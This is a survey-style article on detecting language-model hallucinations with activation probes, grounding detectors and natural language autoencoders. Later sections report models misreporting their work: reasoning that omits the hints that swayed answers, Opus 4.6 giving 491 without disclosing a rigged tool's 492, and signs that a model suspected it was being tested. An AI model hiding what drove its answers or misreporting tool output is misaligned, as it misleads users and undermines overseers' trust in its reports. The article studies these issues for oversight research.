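These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, so they are only as meaningful as the labels. Obeso and colleagues had a person independently label 50 entities using web search. The person's labels matched Claude's for 84 percent of them, though with so few entities the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent. The team also inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6 percent of the errors but wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities.

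Those error rates are hard to reconcile with the probe's score. If the labeller made random mistakes at those rates, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of at most about 0.83 against those labels, whatever the share of invented entities. The probe with adapters scored 0.90. One explanation is that the labels are more accurate on ordinary model output than in this artificial test.

Another explanation is that the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern the probe has learned. For example, if a real but obscure person has little presence on the web, Claude may answer "Insufficient Information", which counts as a hallucination. A probe that flags unfamiliar names would then be marked correct for a false alarm. Both explanations may be partly right, and a larger set of human labels would help separate them.

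### Does the detector need the model that wrote the text?

A probe can detect made-up content in text from another model almost as well as in text from the model it reads, so it may not depend on a private sign that the model is guessing. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models process text that another had written, and applied the reading model's own probe. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the reading model's own text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also worked about as well when the team trained it on text from Llama-3.1-8B.

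*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) found that an outside model, even a smaller one, can match or beat the model that wrote the text at locating the token where a hallucination begins. The writing model's activations therefore seem to contain little that another model can't reconstruct from the text.

This suggests that the probes largely detect whether a statement looks wrong or unfamiliar to the model that reads it. Consistent with this, Obeso and colleagues also found that every probe did worse on text written by larger models, perhaps because that text includes correct facts that the reading model can't recall. Probes attached to larger models did better overall, although they also had more adapter weights.

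This transfer helps users of closed models. They can't inspect the activations of the model that wrote an answer, but they can run the answer through an open model with a probe, which requires processing the text again. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) also report in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that probes on small open models work on text from other models.

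Han and colleagues tested probes for long text on models with up to 405 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in Obeso and colleagues' study. Han and colleagues' probes needed only one generated answer and performed about as well as methods that sample many, with up to 100 times less computation. Obeso and colleagues' probes, by contrast, outperformed semantic entropy by a wide margin. The size of such a margin depends on the competing method and on how well the researchers adapted it to long text.

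Activations can look much less useful when they are compared with a stronger baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one detector, then measured how much adding activations improved it. The AUC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

A probe can thus perform well by itself and still give a developer little information that the output doesn't. The experiment doesn't show whether this holds for long answers, where a developer has to locate errors as well as detect them, and where a probe can replace several other measurements with almost no extra computation. But a comparison with a single weak measure, such as token entropy, is not good evidence that the activations contain information the output lacks.

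### Answers that ignore the documents

All of these detectors compare statements with what is true in the world. A RAG system also has to catch statements that its documents don't support. A sign of unfamiliarity doesn't help when the model writes a familiar date from memory, so the detector has to establish whether the model used the document.

Lookback Lens, a 2024 method, uses only attention maps to detect unsupported statements. For each attention head, it compares the attention on the supplied text with the attention on the words the model has just written, and a classifier learns which patterns accompany such statements. If the heads that usually attend to the archive page attend mostly to the model's own sentence when it writes the date, that suggests the date is unsupported. It doesn't prove it, because a head can attend to a passage without the passage affecting the answer.

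ReDeEP, another detector for RAG systems, measures how well certain attention heads carry over information from the documents and how much other components add from the model's parametric memory. The risk of hallucination is highest when memory contributes a lot and the documents contribute little. This comes close to distinguishing answers that use a source from those that merely cite it.

Researchers can also train an ordinary probe on labels for whether a passage supports a response, instead of whether the response is true. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), Llama-2-7B answered about 15,000 questions, each with a passage that might contain the answer. Another model, Mistral-7B, labeled each response by whether the passage supported it, and the researchers trained probes to predict these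 labels from Llama's activations. The trained probes needed neither Mistral nor a reference answer, and they added a few milliseconds to responses that took about four seconds to generate.

The most accurate of the five designs used transformers to combine information across layers and tokens, which suggests that the signal is spread through the network. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly tracks how a model's components update the activations from layer to layer, rather than reading them at one point. It reports better detection with fewer parameters.

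The labels used by Salehmohamed and colleagues also limit what their probes can show. When the passage has no answer, the right response is to say so, and a probe could classify many of these cases correctly by distinguishing abstentions from answers, which is easier than detecting that a specific date is missing from a passage. Mistral's mistakes also become part of the training data.

Detectors of this kind don't need the original model either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses the activations of a separate observer model, so one detector can check answers from different systems. The detector can test whether an answer fits the documents, but if the observer only reads the finished text, its activations don't directly show how the original model produced it.

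### Detectors in use

The overhead of running a detector is no longer much of an obstacle. The Sing Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, released probes for 29 open models that score every token for hallucination and unsafe content, with less than 0.5 percent overhead. The probes learn from labels for whole responses, which are cheaper than labels for each entity. Training weights all tokens equally until their scores begin to differ, so that random early scores don't mislead the probe. It then gives more weight to tokens with high scores to find the risky parts.

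*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports one of the strongest results of 2026. It uses two probes on Gemma-3-12B. The first finds where each checkable entity begins and ends, and the second estimates the chance that the model invented it. The second probe uses attention to combine activations from across the entity, instead of scoring each token separately. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on test data, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

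The 0.94 can't be compared directly with the 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues reported, because the models and labels differ. It also comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked the entities, whereas in actual use the system has to find them itself. Prasad and colleagues had also trained the model further, using probe scores as a reward, so its activations no longer quite matched those the probe had learned from.

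Under these conditions, 85 percent of the entities that the detector flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 56 percent of all hallucinations. Gemma's long answers contained about 64 checkable entities on average. If 16 of them were hallucinated, the detector would catch about 9, miss about 7 and raise one or two false alarms. The researchers used a fixed threshold of 0.7, not tuned for this test. A lower threshold would catch more hallucinations but also flag more correct facts.

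## Which confabulations do internal-state detectors miss?

Detectors miss some errors even at a low threshold because the signal they rely on is weak or missing. The clearest example is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Wrong answers that never vary

If a model always wrongly answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, its semantic entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. A correct answer that never varies also scores 0, so no entropy threshold can separate the two.

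Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's default answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well detectors distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two sets of questions.

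| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy mostly did worse than guessing, as one would expect if some correct answers vary. If every error scores 0 and 10 percent of correct answers score above 0, the detector ranks those correct answers as more suspicious than any error. The other 90 percent tie with the errors, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.45.

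Probes' performance dropped less, but they also detected self-consistent errors less reliably than inconsistent ones. Across Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If the same is true of current frontier models, which the study didn't test, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

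A second model can help because different models tend to be wrong about different questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model and combined a probe on that model's activations with the original probe. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The gain probably comes from facts that the second model has learned and the first hasn't, which makes the method more like checking the answer against another source than detecting uncertainty in the first model.

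### High certainty despite knowing the answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. But Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can also be certain of a wrong answer when they know the right one. Their test had three steps:

1. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently over several attempts.
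2. They asked the questions again after some extra text. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy.

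The researchers set the threshold for certainty where it best separated correct answers from hallucinations. Between 10 and 40 percent of the hallucinations still counted as certain. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports a similar range of 9 to 43 percent.

These percentages alone could reflect noise, because any threshold on an imperfect measure misclassifies some errors. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors with both extra texts. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, 28 percent of the questions that produced such an error with either text did so with both, compared with about 5 percent for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. This is good evidence that some questions reliably produce confident errors. But the percentages cover only errors that the extra text provoked in models with up to 27 billion parameters, so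 they are a poor guide to how often a current model makes such errors in ordinary use.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's hallucinations began with a token that had a probability of at least 50 percent, while in the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth began with a token at 90 percent or higher.

### Confident errors in financial questions

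The measures that failed in those tests all depend on the model's output. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether probes do better when a model is confident. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from the FinQA dataset. Each question came with an excerpt from a company filing, and the model had to find the right figures and calculate, for example, a percentage change. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all gave the same result.

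Depending on the model, 15 to 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong. On the confident answers, the best single output-based measure had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, and a linear probe had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77. The output-based measures included token probabilities and the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true.

The probe's advantage is real, but its scores are less impressive when compared with a control. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about finance or language. That probe still scored 0.63 in a pilot test, presumably because wrong answers differ from right ones in superficial ways, such as wording.

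A probe that read the model's activations before the model had written anything did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how hard the question is for the model. The signal is useful for deciding which answers to review, but it doesn't show that the model's activations encode an error as it occurs.

If a firm can check only a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, starting with those the probe rates most suspicious will catch about 40 percent of the confident errors and miss the rest. Relying on the model's own judgment would catch 23 percent. The firm would also need to train a new probe for each kind of task, because moving a probe between FinQA and a second financial dataset lowered its AUC by 0.07 to 0.16.

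### Falsehoods learned as facts

If many of the texts in a model's training data repeat a mistake, the model may learn it the same way it learns facts. For example, if most of them said that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, the model would recognize the bridge and readily produce that year, and its activations might look just as they do when it recalls a true date. A detector that looks for signs of guessing would then miss the error.

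There is little direct evidence about these cases. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded them by keeping only questions the model could answer correctly. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may explain some self-consistent errors, but they didn't test this.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods, including one that measures how much a model's activations vary over ten answers to the same prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, this method had an AUC of 0.27, far worse than guessing (0.5). Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to models repeating myths confidently, which makes the activations vary less for false answers than for true ones.

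The pairing of answers in the dataset may also explain this result. The dataset contains 817 pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. If both answers in a pair get nearly the same variance, a classifier trained on the false one will tend to mark the true one as false, and vice versa. This would push the AUC below 0.5 even if models weren't especially confident about myths. A cleaner test would train a model on known falsehoods and then check whether a detector flags them.

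### Do models know when they are wrong?

The success of probes has led some researchers to argue that models have a general internal representation of truth. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) provides some of the best evidence both for and against this idea. Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews.

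Orgad and colleagues first looked for the tokens that carry the most information about errors. Most earlier probes read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the exact answer, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. A detector that reads the wrong token can therefore miss errors that are detectable from the activations at another token.

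The researchers then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence of a general sense of truth than it seems, because a probe that consistently mistook right answers for wrong ones also counted as a success. On new datasets, the probes rarely did better than a simple measure based on the raw scores (logits) of the answer's tokens, which needs no probe. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of questions about facts.

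A model's activations show fairly clearly when its answers to a question vary widely, but they are much less informative about errors it repeats. In a further test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognize each pattern from the activations for a single answer. The probes recognized the pattern with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 when the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

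In some cases, a model does seem to encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. The researchers used a probe to choose the best of the 30 sampled answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of trivia question, including those that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. However, the probe can choose a right answer only if the model produces one, so it can't help with a falsehood that the model repeats all 30 times.

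For many kinds of question, a classifier trained on labeled answers can find information about errors in a model's activations. But a probe trained on trivia mostly does no better than the logits on mathematics or film reviews, which is evidence against a single internal sign of falsehood. It is therefore too strong to say that models know when they are wrong. Detection is also least reliable when the model repeats its mistake, which is when a user has the least reason to suspect one.

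### When the prompt contains the answer

High benchmark scores may overstate how well a detector works in practice. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six datasets put the true answer in the prompt next to a hallucinated one. A detector that reads activations from such a prompt may only be detecting differences in wording between the two answers.

To see how much wording alone could explain, the researchers built a control that compares the words in the two answers without using a language model. On HaluEval, a popular question-and-answer dataset, the control reached an AUC of 0.98, and DRIFT, one of the researchers' own probes, reached 0.96. DRIFT's AUC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

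Only a few methods clearly beat guessing once the researchers accounted for this problem, mainly DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe design. Both need labeled examples of right and wrong answers. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets whose prompts don't contain the answer, both had an AUC of 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged about 0.88 over twelve models. On TruthfulQA, they reached 0.73 and 0.75, only slightly above the control's 0.69, which came from wording alone.

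Both probes failed on RAGTruth, the other dataset without the answer in the prompt, with AUCs of about 0.47. RAGTruth is the most relevant dataset for grounding because its labels record whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. But the comparison left out detectors designed for RAG, such as ReDeEP and Lookback Lens, so it doesn't show that internal states are useless for detecting unfaithful answers.

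The exact figures call for some caution because the paper is inconsistent in places. Its text gives the wording control a score of about 0.50 on HaluBench, but its main results list 0.77. If the higher figure is right, the probes beat the wording control by about 0.14 rather than 0.41. The text also gives every method a score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, while the results list 0.78 for the variance-based method. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval is more convincing because both scores come from the same probe on the same questions.

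### A signal that changes with the dataset

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a possible reason why probes transfer so poorly. They gave three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, right and wrong answers that had been written in advance, and calculated the average activation for each group. The difference between the two averages, δ, is a direction in the space of activations:

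δ = average activation for wrong answers − average activation for right answers

A detector that measures only how far an activation lies along this direction had an average AUC of 0.83 across three datasets. A linear probe that used the whole activation reached 0.95, and none of twelve more elaborate designs beat it.

Removing δ from the activations reduced the probe's AUC to 0.50, but this doesn't show that δ contains the whole signal. Once the two groups have the same average activation, every weighted sum of the activation's numbers also has the same average in both groups, so a linear probe is almost bound to fail. The gap between 0.83 and 0.95 is more informative because it shows that the other directions also help.

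The direction also changed from one dataset to the next. Directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics. Lee and colleagues conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. This is plausible, but the two halves also share a format and writing style, which could make their directions similar.

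The researchers also ran a small test on one Qwen model. The probe for prewritten answers had an AUC of 0.94, but when they applied the direction δ from those answers to answers the model had written itself, the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. A developer who tests a detector only on prewritten text could release one that fails on the model's own answers. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on text that models had generated.

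Retraining helps only partly. A probe trained on one dataset and then retrained on 500 labeled examples from another had an average AUC of 0.70 on the new dataset, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained fully on it.

### Rare errors and false alarms

A detector with a good AUC can still be wrong about most of the entities it flags. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 entities in a model's answers are invented. A detector with 80 percent recall flags 40 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10 percent, it also flags 95 of the 950 real entities. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 percent, are correct.

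The general formula is

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of entities that are invented, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The table shows how the same detector would perform on 1,000 entities as invented ones become rarer.

| Share invented | Invented entities flagged | Real entities flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 73% |
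| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Half of the answers in the HaluEval and HaluBench samples that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used were hallucinated. That proportion doesn't affect the AUC, but it can give a misleading idea of how often a flag will be right in everyday use. If a detector's error rates stay the same while models invent fewer entities, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms, and users may start to ignore it.

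The flags are still useful at the 5 percent rate. A flagged entity is six times as likely to be invented as an average one, and only 10 of the 865 unflagged entities (about 1 percent) are invented. That may be enough to decide what to check first, but not to delete flagged text automatically, because most of the deleted entities would be real.

A developer can also raise the threshold. When Wang flagged only the most suspicious 5 percent of Qwen's confident answers, 79 percent of the flags were right, but they caught only 17 percent of the errors. Flagging 30 percent of the answers caught 60 percent of the errors, but only 45 percent of the flags were right.

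### Errors with no invented entity

A detector for invented names and dates would miss the error in "Jack Lang designed the Sydney Harbour Bridge," because Lang and the bridge are both real and only the stated relation between them is false. Lang was a politician and did not design the bridge.

Detectors trained on whole answers can catch some of these errors. Winobias, one of the datasets that Orgad and colleagues used, asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, so a wrong answer picks the wrong person but doesn't invent anyone. Probes trained on this dataset and placed at the exact answer had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 for two models. However, the questions are short and all of one type, while a long biography may contain dozens of relations of many types.

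False conclusions drawn from true facts are harder to locate. Lang was premier when the bridge opened, so a model might infer that his government decided to build it. But work began in 1923, before he first took office. The mistake is in the inference, and each fact behind it would pass a check.

The financial questions provide some evidence about such errors. Suppose a company's revenue rises from $200 million to $250 million. A model that divides the increase by the new figure will report growth of 20 percent instead of 25 percent, though it has copied both numbers correctly. Wang classified the confident errors by comparing each model's reasoning with the correct calculation. Between 38 and 53 percent were computation errors like this one, with the right figures but a wrong result. Another 27 to 38 percent left out a needed figure, for example because the model read the wrong row or year.

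For computation errors, all the output measures combined had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, while the probe reached 0.70 to 0.74. So internal states contain some information about bad reasoning. But the probe averages the activations over the whole response and produces a single score, so a reviewer still has to redo the calculation in a flagged answer to find the mistake.

Omissions are different because they leave no text for a detector that scores each token to score. Suppose a user asks what happened at the opening of the bridge, and the model answers that Lang cut the ribbon. He did, but only after Francis de Groot, a member of a right-wing paramilitary group, had ridden up on a horse and slashed the ribbon with a sword. The answer is true but leaves out the event that the ceremony is best known for. It isn't strictly a hallucination, since it contains no false or unsupported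 statement, but it could mislead a reader as badly as one. Finding the omission requires comparing the answer with a fuller account of the day.

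## Can the explanations themselves be confabulated?

A probe's score can mark an answer as suspicious, but it doesn't show how the model produced the answer. Asking the model produces a self-explanation, like the citations it writes, and this comes from the same next-token prediction as the rest of its text. A model might write that it took a bridge's opening date from the archive page simply because people usually write that after looking something up.

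### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Many models now write a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't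 explain the omissions.

These rates come from 2025 models and depend on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Feng and colleagues in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But that test used only one kind of hint, which pushes a model toward agreeing with someone's stated opinion.

The hint experiment resembles the tests in which researchers change a document in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If a guidebook can sway a model as a hint does, the model's reasoning may discuss only the archive page and omit the guidebook. Every sentence of that reasoning could be true, and the reader would still be misled about where the answer came from.

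### Carrying the one

A self-explanation can also describe a method that the model didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining them gives 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded it for predicting the right digits by any method.

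The explanation fits the definition of a confabulation, since the model lacked information about its own workings and gave a plausible account instead. The arithmetic is correct, so fact-checking it would not reveal the confabulation.

### Limited evidence of introspection

Models seem to have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Jack Lindsey added a direction for a known concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. In the successful cases, it reported the injection before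 the concept had affected its text, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from what it had written.

Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also added the activation for "bread" at an earlier point, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. So the model seems to have consulted its earlier state to decide whether the word was intended, then confabulated the explanation.

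The model succeeded only 20 percent of the time with strong artificial signals and the best settings, which is too low for a user to rely on its answer to "Did you make that date up?" The experiment's task, naming a concept, was also easier than working out whether a year came from a document or from the model's weights.

### Do self-explanations help predict what a model will do?

If an explanation describes how a model works, it should help an observer predict the model's other answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised the share of exactly correct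 predictions, in percentage points.

| Model | Explanation written after the answer | Most influential sentence in the passage | Reasoning written before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 16.9 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 14.7 | 22.3 |

An explanation written after the answer, which is what a user gets by asking "why?", helped very little. A sentence chosen by context attribution helped three to five times as much, but the gains mostly disappeared when another model rewrote the attribution results in smoother prose.

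The reasoning written before the answer looks best, but much of its benefit isn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. It probably helped the judge mainly by clarifying what the passage contains, so the improvement is weaker evidence that the reasoning reveals how Llama reached its answer.

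Some researchers have tried to train models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares the parts of the input that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. Training the model to prefer explanations with a closer match improved the match without lowering accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data improved it much less. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes using existing measures of faithfulness as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both approaches are limited by the quality of the measure they optimize, and different attribution methods don't always identify the same parts of the input as important.

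### Asking another model to read the activations

Researchers can train a second model to describe a model's activations instead of relying on the model's account of itself. One such model, an activation oracle, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and answers a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, usually because they know the prompt that produced the activation.

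In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also hallucinated confidently. When asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable.

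An oracle can base a plausible answer on the question alone. If an analyst asks whether a model invented the opening date of a bridge, the oracle can answer yes because the question makes invention seem likely, without detecting any sign of it in the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

The same team at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't require a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

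- The activation verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
- The activation reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a list of numbers, which should be as close as possible to the original activation.

The training objective is to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the version rebuilt from the description z:

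loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from their descriptions. The verbalizer writes these descriptions and learns by reinforcement learning, where descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error receive a higher reward.

To express how good the reconstructions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

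variance explained = 1 − (loss / loss from always guessing the average activation)

Suppose that always guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the NLA has a loss of 0.15. The variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an NLA that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation, so training starts with Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. Training both modules on these guesses brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

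### Why a good reconstruction doesn't require true statements

The loss does not measure whether a description is true. It rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description. Because the two modules train together, they can converge on any use of words that makes this reconstruction work.

Suppose the verbalizer writes "the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge" whenever the model reads about the opening of a famous bridge. The reconstructor would learn which activations tend to go with that phrase. Since the activations for two famous bridges are probably similar, the reconstruction for a text about the Sydney Harbour Bridge could be fairly accurate, and the reward would be high. But anyone reading the description would think the text was about San Francisco.

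In the extreme case, the modules could develop a private code, with meanings that people can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false detail such as "the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge" is still false after translation.

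### Which claims tend to be true?

An NLA's claims about the text the model was processing are easy to check, because the researchers have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

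The NLA's claims about the theme of a text were right more often than its claims about names, quotations and other details. With a text about Korean historical records, for example, it correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. They resemble ordinary chatbot hallucinations, in which the topic is right but the date or title is invented.

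The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final description was more often true if it had appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. In practice, they look for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. Repetition isn't proof, though, because neighboring tokens often have similar activations and the verbalizer could make the same mistake about each of them.

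The reconstructor provides only a weak check on whether a single claim in a description is true. The test is to delete the claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But the results for individual claims were noisy, and deleting a false claim that was related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting an irrelevant one.

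### The tool that returned 492

The most useful example for grounding comes from Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different result, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

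The user got the right number but could easily have believed that it came from the tool. This is the same problem as citing a page the model didn't use, except that here the tool's output didn't match the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with an NLA, whose descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer instead of using the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception and to the answer being incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. A plan to deceive the user should have produced such references earlier, so the researchers concluded that the model had probably just registered the discrepancy.

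They then checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly a model's internal features affect a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When it wrote its answer, the model drew on both the earlier result and the tool's output, but more on the earlier result.

The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from, but it doesn't settle whether the references to deception were accurate. That part of the interpretation still depends on the NLA and on where in the text the references appeared.

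### Claims about what a model was thinking

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its plain-language summary of the research, Anthropic acknowledges that the errors found in claims about the text could extend to claims about the model's internal reasoning. Those claims are harder to verify because researchers can't check them against the prompt and have to test them indirectly.

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and made related edits, such as changing carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's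 activation. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but it tests only the description's main theme, not its details.

Another way to check the descriptions is to change the situation and see whether they change as expected. In transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, 16 percent had NLA descriptions with signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although the model never wrote this down. According to Anthropic, the figure for ordinary conversations on its website was below 1 percent. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The comparison suggests that the descriptions contain real information about the model's state, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the percentages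 aren't calibrated, so the 16 percent figure doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 16 percent of the time.

A similar comparison could test whether NLAs help with hallucinations. Researchers could ask a model about real people and invented ones, then count how often the descriptions mention guessing or unfamiliarity. A clear difference between the two groups would be useful even if many individual descriptions were wrong.

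### Forum tests of NLAs

Since Anthropic released its code, independent researchers have posted tests of NLAs on online forums. These reports are informal and each covers a single open model, but they examine more directly than the original study whether explanations that allow accurate reconstruction are also true.

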